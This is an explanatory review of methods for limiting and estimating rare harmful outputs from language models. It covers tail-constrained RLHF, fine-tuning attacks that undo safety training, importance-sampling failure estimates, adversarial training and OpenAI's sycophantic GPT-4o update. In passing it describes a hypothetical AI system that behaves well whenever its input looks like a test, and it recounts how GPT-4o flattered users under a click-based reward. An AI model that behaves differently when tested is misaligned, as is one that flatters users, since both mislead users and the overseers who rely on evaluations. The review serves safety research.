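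GPT-4 gave the models lower safety ratings, on a mostly different set of prompts. It rated 68.6% of answers from Llama trained with RePO as safe, compared with 45.9% for Safe RLHF. RePO again ranked higher, but nearly a third of its answers failed.

### High confidence about an average

Even an average limit can fail if the sample used to check it is unrepresentative. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF, which works as follows:

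1. Researchers set aside some of the prompts for a final test.
2. They train on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation to stay below the threshold.
3. They run the trained model on the prompts they set aside and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost.
4. If the bound is below the threshold, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

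At a 90% confidence level, the algorithm has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose true average cost is above the threshold, but many individual answers can still exceed it. Suppose a model's costs on 4,000 test prompts average −5, with a standard deviation of 10. The upper bound on the average is then about −4.8, so the model passes a threshold of zero. But if the costs are normally distributed, 31% of the answers have costs above zero. Testing on four million prompts would move the bound to −4.99 without changing that percentage.

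The pessimistic limit used in training discourages some compensation. In the example with costs of −10 and +5, the standard deviation is 7.5, so the model fails whenever the limit uses a multiple of the standard deviation larger than a third. In the paper's settings, the multiple exceeds a third at least for batches of up to 200 answers. But an unusually safe answer raises the standard deviation just as an unusually unsafe one does.

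The confidence bound assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation if a few rare answers have extremely high costs. Suppose ordinary answers have a cost of −5 and one in 10,000 has a cost of 100,000, so that the true average is about +5. A test of 4,000 prompts has a 67% chance of containing none of the high-cost answers, in which case the model passes. Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound without assuming a normal distribution, but it requires a known maximum cost. The guarantee also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test, and according to the paper, new jailbreaks could break it.

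Chittepu and colleagues checked the guarantee by running the procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It never returned a model whose average cost exceeded the threshold of zero. Thirty independent trials without a failure would support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 9.5% at 95% confidence, just below the promised 10%. But the trials weren't fully independent, because they reused data from the same pool. Every model also passed the final test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject a bad one.

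A second experiment used Llama3.2-3B and five thresholds from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12, but each result comes from a single run.

The same procedure could give a more useful guarantee if unsafe answers were scored 1 and safe answers 0. The average would then be the share of unsafe answers. If none of 4,000 test answers were unsafe, the rule of three would support an upper limit of about 1 in 1,300 on that share, to the extent that the safety judgments were correct.

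### Improving on a reference model's costs

In a later paper from the same group, Chittepu and colleagues describe RAD (risk-sensitive alignment via dominance), a method that compares the new model with a reference model. Their substitute for dominance requires the new model's total improvement across the cost quantiles to reach a minimum, which was 10 in the experiments.

A model can meet this requirement and still have a worse tail, even if the designer counts only the worst quantiles. Suppose every answer from the reference model costs 0, while the new model's answers cost −20 in 99% of cases and 1,000 in the other 1%. Among the worst 10% of the new model's answers, nine tenths still cost −20. The improvement over these quantiles is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the model passes. But its CVaR over the worst 10% has risen from 0 to 82, because CVaR includes the remaining tenth, which cost 1,000 each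 and which the requirement excludes.

The paper's theorem accounts for this by guaranteeing a reduction in CVaR of at least the required improvement minus any deterioration at other quantiles. Here, that lower bound is 10 − 100 = −90. Chittepu and colleagues expect the deterioration to shrink toward zero during training. Their results are consistent with this, since every version of RAD had a lower weighted cost than the reference model. A designer who wanted a guarantee could add a limit on the deterioration.

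They trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B with different weights and compared them with Safe RLHF. To make the comparison fair, they set Safe RLHF's average cost limit to −10. The table shows five of the seven versions. The last column gives results on HarmBench, a benchmark of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged which of two answers was less harmful.

| Weights on the cost quantiles | Answers rated safe | Average cost compared with Safe RLHF | HarmBench against Safe RLHF: win / tie / loss |
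|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | Similar | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| Rising as a power | 96% | Similar | 30% / 49% / 21% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | Similar | 28% / 52% / 20% |
| Only the worst quantiles (CVaR) | 97% | Higher | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| Close to a single quantile | 88% | Higher | 40% / 29% / 32% |

The CVaR version reduced the share of unsafe answers from Safe RLHF's 7% to 3% although its average cost was higher, so a lower average cost can't explain the improvement. This result is better evidence for tail limits than the RePO table. The version with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, which suggests that the extra weight on bad answers mattered more than the comparison with a reference model.

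The reward model also preferred the CVaR version's answers less often than Safe RLHF's. On HarmBench, the CVaR version's wins and losses against Safe RLHF were about equal given the variation between runs. The two versions with smoothly rising weights had a clearer advantage over Safe RLHF on that benchmark.

CVaR can also be applied to the reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes risk-averse RLHF, which maximizes the average reward of only the worst fraction of responses. This discourages answers that score low for any reason. If the reward model gives a harmful answer a high score, that answer isn't in the tail that training targets.

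### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

Fine-tuning can also undo safety training, for example when a customer fine-tunes a chatbot on data that includes harmful answers. Entesari and Fazlyab try to prevent this with a chance constraint on a set of prompts paired with safe answers. At most 5% of the safe answers may have a log loss more than 0.1 nats higher than when fine-tuning began.

As with other chance constraints, training uses a smooth substitute for the yes-or-no count. With the paper's main settings, the substitute simplifies to ten times the degradation, or zero if the example has improved. Requiring its average to be at most 0.05 is therefore the same as requiring

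E[max(degradation, 0)] ≤ 0.005 nats

This is the same kind of average that RePO penalizes, with degradation in place of cost. Keeping it within the training limit guarantees that the model satisfies the chance constraint, but this is a much stricter requirement. If 4% of examples degraded by 0.2 nats each and the rest stayed the same, the model would satisfy the chance constraint but exceed the training limit.

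The researchers trained each model on 5,000 safe answers, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, half from an ordinary task and half harmful. Afterwards, a classifier estimated the probability that each of the model's answers to 700 harmful prompts was harmful. Answers with an estimate above 0.4 counted as harmful.

The table gives the results for SST-2, the task of classifying a sentence as positive or negative. The 90th percentile is the harm estimate that a tenth of the answers exceed. AsFT penalizes changes to the model that deviate from the direction of its safety training, and SafeLoRA removes parts of such changes after fine-tuning.

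| Model | Method | Harmful answers | 90th percentile | Accuracy on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 0.738 | 94.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | No defense | 54.6% | 0.890 | 97.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | SafeLoRA | 36.3% | 0.721 | 95.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | AsFT | 37.1% | 0.774 | 95.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | Chance constraint | 34.0% | 0.726 | 95.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Before fine-tuning | 54.6% | 0.781 | 98.0% |
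| Qwen-3.5-9B | No defense | 67.0% | 0.898 | 98.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | SafeLoRA | 53.1% | 0.771 | 96.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | AsFT | 52.9% | 0.800 | 97.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Chance constraint | 53.9% | 0.836 | 95.7% |

On the smaller model, the chance constraint prevented the increase in harmful answers with little loss of accuracy. When the harmful share of the fine-tuning data rose from 5% to 50%, the share of harmful answers rose from 31.1% to 34.0% with the constraint and from 42.5% to 54.6% without a defense.

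On the larger model, SafeLoRA and AsFT had lower 90th percentiles in all three tasks tested, although neither uses a tail constraint. Both were also more accurate on SST-2.

The chance constraint had a clearer advantage on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. After fine-tuning with the constraint, the smaller model solved 26.7% of the problems and gave harmful answers to 36.0% of the harmful prompts. With SafeLoRA and AsFT, it gave harmful answers about as often but solved only about 14% of the problems. Without a defense, it solved 63.3% of the problems and gave harmful answers to 63.7% of the harmful prompts.

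These comparisons don't show whether a limit on the tail works better than a limit on the average, because Entesari and Fazlyab didn't test the same method with an average limit. In one appendix, they compare two ways of solving the chance-constrained problem with the same tail limit. In another, they vary the share of examples allowed to degrade, but raising it from 1% to 20% barely changed the share of harmful answers (31.3% and 31.4%).

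The appendix run closest to an average limit uses a gentler slope for the smooth substitute. If no example improves by more than 0.9 nats, this version limits the plain average of the degradation, so improvements on some examples can offset losses on others. It had slightly fewer harmful answers than the main version (30.3% against 32.0%) and a slightly lower 99th percentile (0.902 against 0.930). However, it also required the safety examples to improve by at least 0.85 nats on average, and this stricter limit may explain the better results.

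The constraint is also limited by the safety of the model it starts from. On this test, the initial safety training raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmful share from 55.3% to 78.6%, and fine-tuning on SST-2 under the chance constraint then left it at 77.6%.

Harm increased despite the constraint when the researchers started from a safer model, a version of Qwen-3.5-4B that another defense, Antibody, had brought down to 20.4% harmful answers. After fine-tuning on SST-2, 37.8% of its answers were harmful, compared with 27.3% for Antibody alone. The researchers suggest that the log loss on recorded safe answers doesn't capture all of the extra safety, and that this starting model may need a tighter limit.

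### An argument for keeping the average

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* limits the average cost across answers, on the grounds that per-answer limits make training focus on the worst violation. RePO sets negative costs to zero before averaging, while the paper's method, CS-RLHF, averages first and penalizes only the amount above the limit. If two answers have costs of −10 and +5 and the limit is zero, RePO's penalty is 2.5λ and CS-RLHF's is zero.

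CS-RLHF's cost model, however, limits how much safe answers can offset unsafe ones, because its scores lie between 0 and 1 and even a very safe answer can't score below zero. If the average score is at most 0.05, at most 10% of answers can score 0.5 or more. With scores in this range, a limit on the average is also a rough limit on the share of unsafe answers.

The objection to per-answer limits is reasonable for methods that train only on the worst answer they can find, but RePO updates on every unsafe answer in a batch, and it stayed helpful in its own tests. The main comparisons in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* don't settle the matter, because they cover only Safe RLHF and two versions of another method with an average limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also criticizes Safe RLHF for guaranteeing safety only on average when jailbreaks call for a guarantee in each instance, but its own method, CS-RLHF,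 doesn't provide that guarantee either.

Human evaluators compared answers to 1,172 prompts and judged CS-RLHF's less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 677 cases and more harmful in 455, with 40 ties. On 120 new jailbreak prompts, CS-RLHF's own cost model rated 106 of CS-RLHF's answers safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. CS-RLHF changes both the cost model and the penalty, so these results don't show how much each change contributed.

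### Enforcing a limit while the model writes

Retraining a model for every new safety requirement is expensive, so some researchers leave it unchanged and steer its output. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) rank candidate answers by reward minus λ times cost. The average cost falls steadily as λ rises, so a binary search on a small set of prompts can find the smallest λ that keeps it within the limit.

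This is still an expected-cost constraint. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.2-3B, the search gave a λ of 0.6. With that value, an unsafe answer with a reward of 10 and a cost of +5 scores 7, while a safe one with a reward of 3 and a cost of −5 scores 6, so the system would return the unsafe answer. The theory also applies only to methods that rank complete answers. For methods that adjust the probability of each next token, the researchers present λ as a heuristic.

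Ranking complete answers gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety among the inference-time methods tested, but Safe RLHF's fine-tuned model had a better balance.

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) aims to guarantee safety in each episode rather than on average. It adapts the remaining-budget idea of Sootla and colleagues to track safety as the model generates text. A small critic network uses the model's internal representations to guide the choice of text, and the method doesn't need a Lagrange multiplier. The paper proves that the generated text is almost surely safe, but "safe" means within the limit on the chosen cost, so the proof doesn't cover harms that the cost misses.

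A simpler way to keep the measured cost of every answer below a limit is to score each finished answer with a judge and refuse to reply if no candidate passes. The hard part is then making the judge accurate enough without causing too many refusals.

### What the comparisons isolate

To measure the effect of a tail limit alone, an experiment would have to keep the starting model, cost model, training algorithm and average cost the same, and none of these experiments does. RePO's test on a model that already met the average limit and RAD's CVaR version come closest. Together, they are good evidence that the form of the limit can change how many ordinary bad answers a small model gives. They are weaker evidence about severity, because the share of unsafe answers counts an answer just over the threshold the same as a disastrous one.

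The judges are a more serious problem, because their errors are about as large as the failure rates they measure. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, human reviewers checked the answers that the cost model had passed and found that 56 of 898 from CS-RLHF (6.2%) and 72 of 786 from Safe RLHF (9.2%) were unsafe. A system that enforced this cost model's limit perfectly could still give an unsafe answer about once in every 16 replies. If the share of answers that a cost model flags drops from 7% to 3%, the language model may therefore have become safer, or it may have learned which harmful answers the cost model misses.

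Two studies got very different results from the same judge, Safe RLHF's cost model. RePO reports that it rated 90.6% of answers from the Safe RLHF version of Alpaca safe, while CS-RLHF reports that it passed only 9.4% of Safe RLHF's answers. The studies used different prompts, but harder prompts can't explain most of the gap, because human reviewers confirmed that at least 71% of the answers in CS-RLHF's test were safe. The two teams may have used different scales or thresholds.

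The meaning of a threshold can also be unclear within a single study. HC-RLHF's cost model learns only from comparisons, without the safe and unsafe labels that Safe RLHF uses. Adding the same number to every cost leaves all the comparisons unchanged, so they can't determine which answers should be above zero.

General-purpose models have problems as judges too. When Chittepu and colleagues varied λ in the method that ranks complete answers, GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed, although its harmlessness ratings did rise with λ for the methods that adjust each next token. Across all the methods, its helpfulness and harmlessness scores correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialized reward and cost models. Its ratings seem to reflect mostly overall quality, which makes them a poor check on a method that trades helpfulness against harmlessness.

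Even with a perfect judge, these methods would learn little from very rare failures. RePO trains for helpfulness alone unless a batch contains an unsafe answer. If a model fails once in a million answers and each batch has 128, a failure appears in about one batch in 7,800. RAD's estimated cost quantiles would rarely include the failure either, and HC-RLHF's final test on 4,000 prompts would miss it 99.6% of the time. To train against such a failure, researchers would first have to find prompts that make it more common.

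## Tests and forecasts of rare failures

A claim about every episode can't be more reliable than the measurements behind it. By the rule of three, ordinary testing needs millions of runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a million, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each run. Most of their methods replace the missing runs with an assumption, for example that the worst cases follow a smooth curve. The resulting estimate depends on that assumption and applies only to the mix of episodes that the testers sampled.

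### Forecasting from the worst queries

A test that collects one answer per query shows only whether that answer was harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows a given behavior. A hundred queries that all got harmless answers may have very different elicitation probabilities, and the highest of these give some evidence of how high the probability gets in a much larger set of queries.

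The forecast works as follows:

1. Testers draw between 100 and 1,000 queries from the distribution they expect in use and estimate each query's elicitation probability, p.
2. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. They take the ten highest scores and calculate, for each one, the fraction S of queries that score at least that high.
4. They fit a straight line to these ten points, log S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
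5. To forecast the worst of n queries, they find the score at which S = 1/n, which is −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, and the line implies that it does so again each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 queries would then have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 460, the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60, and the worst of a million about 1 in 15.

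The same line also gives the share of queries above any chosen threshold and the chance that at least one of n answers is harmful. That chance can be high even if no single query often gets a harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models with requests for instructions about 19 dangerous substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful output or keyword instead of any harmful answer. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest.

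| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Most forecasts of the highest probability were closer than that, with 72% within a factor of ten. But if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The extreme-value method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, and the bell curve 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

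The longest forecasts covered deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but a billion queries is six orders of magnitude more than a test of 1,000. They also note that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. If one query in a million contains a phrase that makes the model fail every time, the ten highest scores out of 1,000 will almost certainly come from other queries, and the fitted line will not reflect that phrase.

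The method also assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test cases where the distributions differ. A user who rewrites a request after each refusal produces queries from a different distribution. The researchers suggest repeating the fit on live traffic, which would catch gradual changes but might catch a sudden one too late.

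### Estimating one query's failure rate

Measuring elicitation probabilities by plain sampling takes many queries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests 10,000 times each to five open models, without jailbreaks. They compared the results with a single answer per request, generated by always choosing the most probable next token.

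| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To reduce the cost, they use importance sampling. Testers sample answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the alteration:

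estimate = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of that answer under the original and altered models. If the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 100,000, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

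Importance sampling is correct on average, but a single estimate can be much too low if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original gives one kind of harmful answer once in a million tries and a second kind once in 10,000. The altered model gives the first kind half the time and the second only once in 100,000 tries. A test with 500 samples from the altered model has a 99.5% chance of missing the second kind, in which case its estimate of the original's rate of harmful answers will be about 100 times too low.

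Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per query, leaving out queries with no failures in those samples. Their lowest estimates are far too small to check this way. One request to Phi-4 had an estimated failure rate of 5 × 10⁻¹², or one harmful answer in 200 billion.

That same request shows that such an estimate can mean little for any other wording. The researchers had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request. Under the most harmful paraphrase, Phi-4's estimated failure rate rose to 0.15%, about 300 million times the original figure. The paraphrases weren't written to get around safety training, so an ordinary user could cause such an increase by accident.

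Testing many wordings of each request helps predict rare failures. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to predict the worst failure rates among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they seem to have split the paraphrases at random. If so, nearly every request had paraphrases in both groups, and the test would show only that the method can predict failures on new wordings of familiar requests.

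The method also requires access to the model's weights, and it relies on an automatic judge. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, even a model that never fails will have an estimated failure rate of about 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling reduces the number of answers the judge has to evaluate, but it doesn't correct the judge's mistakes.

### Probabilities too small to check by sampling

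To test an estimator on rarer events, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built such cases from three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random sequences of tokens, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code, and the rare event was that the model's top prediction for the next token was a particular target. To measure the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of input, then chose targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could run the model only 65,536 times, usually too few for plain sampling to produce the target even once.

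Two of the methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that make the target more likely. The others extrapolate from the network's internal activations and don't need to find any input that produces the target. The better of these, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), records the activations for ordinary inputs and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so that 65,536 inputs yield about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations, and counts how many produce the target.

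QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Suppose the target requires an unusual value in both parts, and each value occurs once in 10,000 inputs. QLD then estimates a probability of one in 100 million, but if the two values always occur together, the true probability is one in 10,000.

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the formula

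r − log r − 1

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, while one ten times too high costs 1.4. Both importance sampling methods scored better than QLD, which in turn did better than a simple bell-curve extrapolation. However, many of the raw estimates were zero, which makes the formula infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates to fit the known probabilities before scoring them. Nobody could do this for a real rare failure, because the true probability is what the tester wants to find out.

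Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, remove this step by using a different penalty:

∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt, from the true probability p to the estimate

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily the penalty weighs underestimates relative to overestimates. If ε is ignored, the two are weighed equally at α = 1.5, and α = 2 gives Wu and Hilton's formula when the results are scaled to be comparable across probabilities. The penalty is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting anything other than their honest estimate.

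They also propose a new estimator based on multilevel splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones:

1. Draw a set of artificial activations from a distribution fitted to the model's real ones, and score each by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice.
2. Set a threshold that only the better-scoring activations pass. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of those that passed.
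3. Move the copies around at random, rejecting any move that would take one below the threshold.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target token wins, then multiply together the fractions that passed at each stage.

If one activation in ten passes at each stage, nine stages reach a probability of one in a billion.

On Wu and Hilton's test problems, the best estimator depended on the penalty. With α = 1.5, multilevel splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, and this penalty punishes overestimates lightly. A developer deciding whether a product is safe to release might prefer QLD's bias, but it would cause false alarms.

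Even the reference probabilities are uncertain at this scale. A token with a probability of one in a billion turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured frequency has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. The method may reach activations that no text could produce, and the fitted distribution can be wrong in the tail. These experiments also involve single tokens from tiny models, which are very different from harmful conversations with large models.

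Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop methods that don't search for failing inputs. If a model computes a cryptographic hash of its input, no feasible search can find an input that gives a particular 256-bit result, but the probability of that result is easy to estimate, at about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies this idea to an AI system that behaves well whenever its input looks like a test. Testers might never see it fail, but its internal structure could still show a higher chance of catastrophe than an honest system's would. For example, if an action is catastrophic only when 20 internal features are active at once, and each is independently active 1% of the time, the estimated probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰.

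The center acknowledged that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling. One difficulty is that the methods fit a model of the network's activations by minimizing KL divergence, which is an average. A feature that is active only when the system is about to do something lethal has almost no effect on that average, so the fitted model may leave it out. The methods can miss rare failures for the same reason that maximum likelihood does.

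All these estimates depend on the chosen distribution of inputs. As with best-of-n sampling, a limit on probability ratios would help. If no input is more than 1,000 times as likely in real use as in testing, a failure probability of one in a billion in testing can rise to at most one in a million in real use. But an adversary who knows a failing input can send it every time, so there may be no useful limit in that case. Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution so broad that it gives some probability to every input the system could meet, though the failure probability to look for would then be extremely small.

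### Searching for failures and retraining

In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs on which a system fails and add them to its training data. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested how reliable this could make a classifier at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. A language model added one sentence to a short story excerpt, and the classifier blocked the sentence if it seemed to describe an injury to a character. The study treated any injury the classifier missed as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

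The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labeled examples. They then ran three rounds of search and retraining, in which contractors wrote examples that fooled the classifier, a language model paraphrased them, and contractors wrote more using a software tool. For a fair comparison, they trained each new classifier on the same total number of examples as the first.

They also set a very strict threshold, which blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations. This barely affected the quality of the stories, as people preferred filtered continuations to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time. Quality held up because the language model could always write another sentence, but a car that must act immediately can't keep trying alternatives.

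| Measure | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injurious continuations missed in an ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Same, with the software tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Retraining made failures about twice as hard to find on purpose but had no visible effect on how often they occurred by chance. The test was too small to rule out an improvement, and probably too small to detect even a halving of the miss rate. With two misses out of 2,447, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 0.26%. The final classifier would have let through roughly 74,000 test continuations, of which two were injurious, or about 1 in 37,000.

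Ziegler, writing as dmz, later gave a more sober account of the project in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). Redwood Research had wanted a system that never produced an injurious continuation, as far as the team could tell, and it did not achieve this. The team also corrected an early claim that the software tool was about 1,000 times more efficient, which was based on a comparison with random sampling. When contractors worked both with and without the tool, it saved only about 35% to 40% of their time.

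The time needed to find a failure is a useful measure because it requires no assumption about how often users will meet one. But the result applies only to the testers and methods used. The Alignment Research Center points out that users may explore inputs the testers never considered, or search deliberately with more resources than the testers had. A capable system might also behave well because it suspects it is in training. Wu and Hilton add that training against one search method generally protects only weakly against others.

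Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate of its failure rate is essentially adversarial training, because the estimate comes from failing inputs found by search. Training it to lower an estimate like QLD's would be different because that estimate needs no failing input. Latent adversarial training, a more recent method, also avoids the search for failing inputs, by disturbing the network's internal activations during training. It could help with failures that nobody can trigger, but the disturbed activations may not match any that real inputs produce.

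### Robot trials and conformal prediction

Robot engineers usually have far fewer trials. The standard tool is an exact confidence bound, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. If a robot succeeds in 48 of 50 independent trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 12%, the rate at which two or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance. If it succeeds in all 50, the bound is 5.8%.

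Such a bound holds only if the engineers choose the policy before the test. Suppose they train 20 versions of a policy that each fail 8% of the time, test each version 50 times and report the best. There is a 27% chance that at least one version has a perfect record, and the engineers would then report an upper bound of 5.8%, which is below the true failure rate. The bound is supposed to be wrong at most 5% of the time. Running 50 new trials on the chosen version restores the guarantee.

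Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the 1990s onward, gives a different kind of promise. It turns the predictions of any model into ranges that contain the truth with a chosen probability. For a robot that moves among people, it could work as follows:

1. Engineers record n calibration episodes. In each one, they note the largest gap between where the robot's model predicted a person would be and where that person went.
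2. They choose an allowed failure rate α and sort the n gaps from smallest to largest.
3. They take the gap at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the safety margin.
4. In use, the robot stays at least that far from every predicted position.

With 99 episodes and α = 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest gap. If the new episode is drawn in the same way as the others, its gap is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the margin. This holds however bad the prediction model is, although a bad model makes the margin very wide. Because the engineers score each episode by its largest gap, the guarantee covers every step of the episode.

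The 90% is an average over the calibration sets that the engineers might have recorded, so the true coverage of a margin set from any particular 99 episodes may be higher or lower. In about one case in ten, it will be below 86%. The 90% is also an average over situations. If 10% of episodes take place in the rain, a margin that always works in dry weather and never works in the rain still has 90% coverage. Engineers can calibrate separately for rain, but then they need enough rainy episodes.

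Rare failures require a lot of data here too. For α = one in a million, the formula requires at least 999,999 calibration episodes. With fewer, the required position is past the end of the list, so the only valid margin is infinite.

The guarantee also fails if the new episodes differ from those used for calibration. If rain becomes five times as common, coverage in the example drops from 90% to 50%, and someone who can choose when the robot runs could reduce it to zero. The robot can also cause such a shift itself, because people walk differently around a robot that keeps its distance. The gaps recorded before engineers added the margin may then no longer apply. Engineers can recalibrate as conditions change, but the margin then adjusts only after the robot has made mistakes.

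### Consistency on easy questions

Benchmarks can also measure whether a model succeeds every time, instead of its average success rate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers tested 18 models on repeated tries.

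The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. When one success was enough, all five scored 100%, so they were able to solve the tasks but didn't do so reliably. High single-try accuracy can hide this, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time.

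Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. A developer who saw only the overall score could easily overestimate a model's reliability at reading images.

These percentages aren't failure rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong in four tries. That makes failures more common than in an ordinary sample of easy questions. With 136 groups of questions, the benchmark is also too small to measure very rare failures. Even a perfect record would show only that a model fails on fewer than about 2% of similar groups. That limit wouldn't apply to longer conversations, or to a user who keeps changing the question until the model gets it wrong.

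## The record of deployed systems

Deployed systems run far more episodes than any test, and they meet situations that arise in real use, not ones a tester had to guess. Their makers also publish averages, so good average results can be compared with the bad episodes that occurred alongside them. It is harder to determine whether training caused those episodes.

### A ChatGPT update that users liked

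On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

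Even a modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the signal from users' clicks scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If clicks make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not give the real weights.)

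The new model did well on most of OpenAI's tests before release. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. The A/B test was a poor check on the new training signal because both measured users' approval. If a user gave a thumbs-up to an answer that encouraged a reckless decision, the answer counted as a success in both.

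Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy, and no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, the company could see a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

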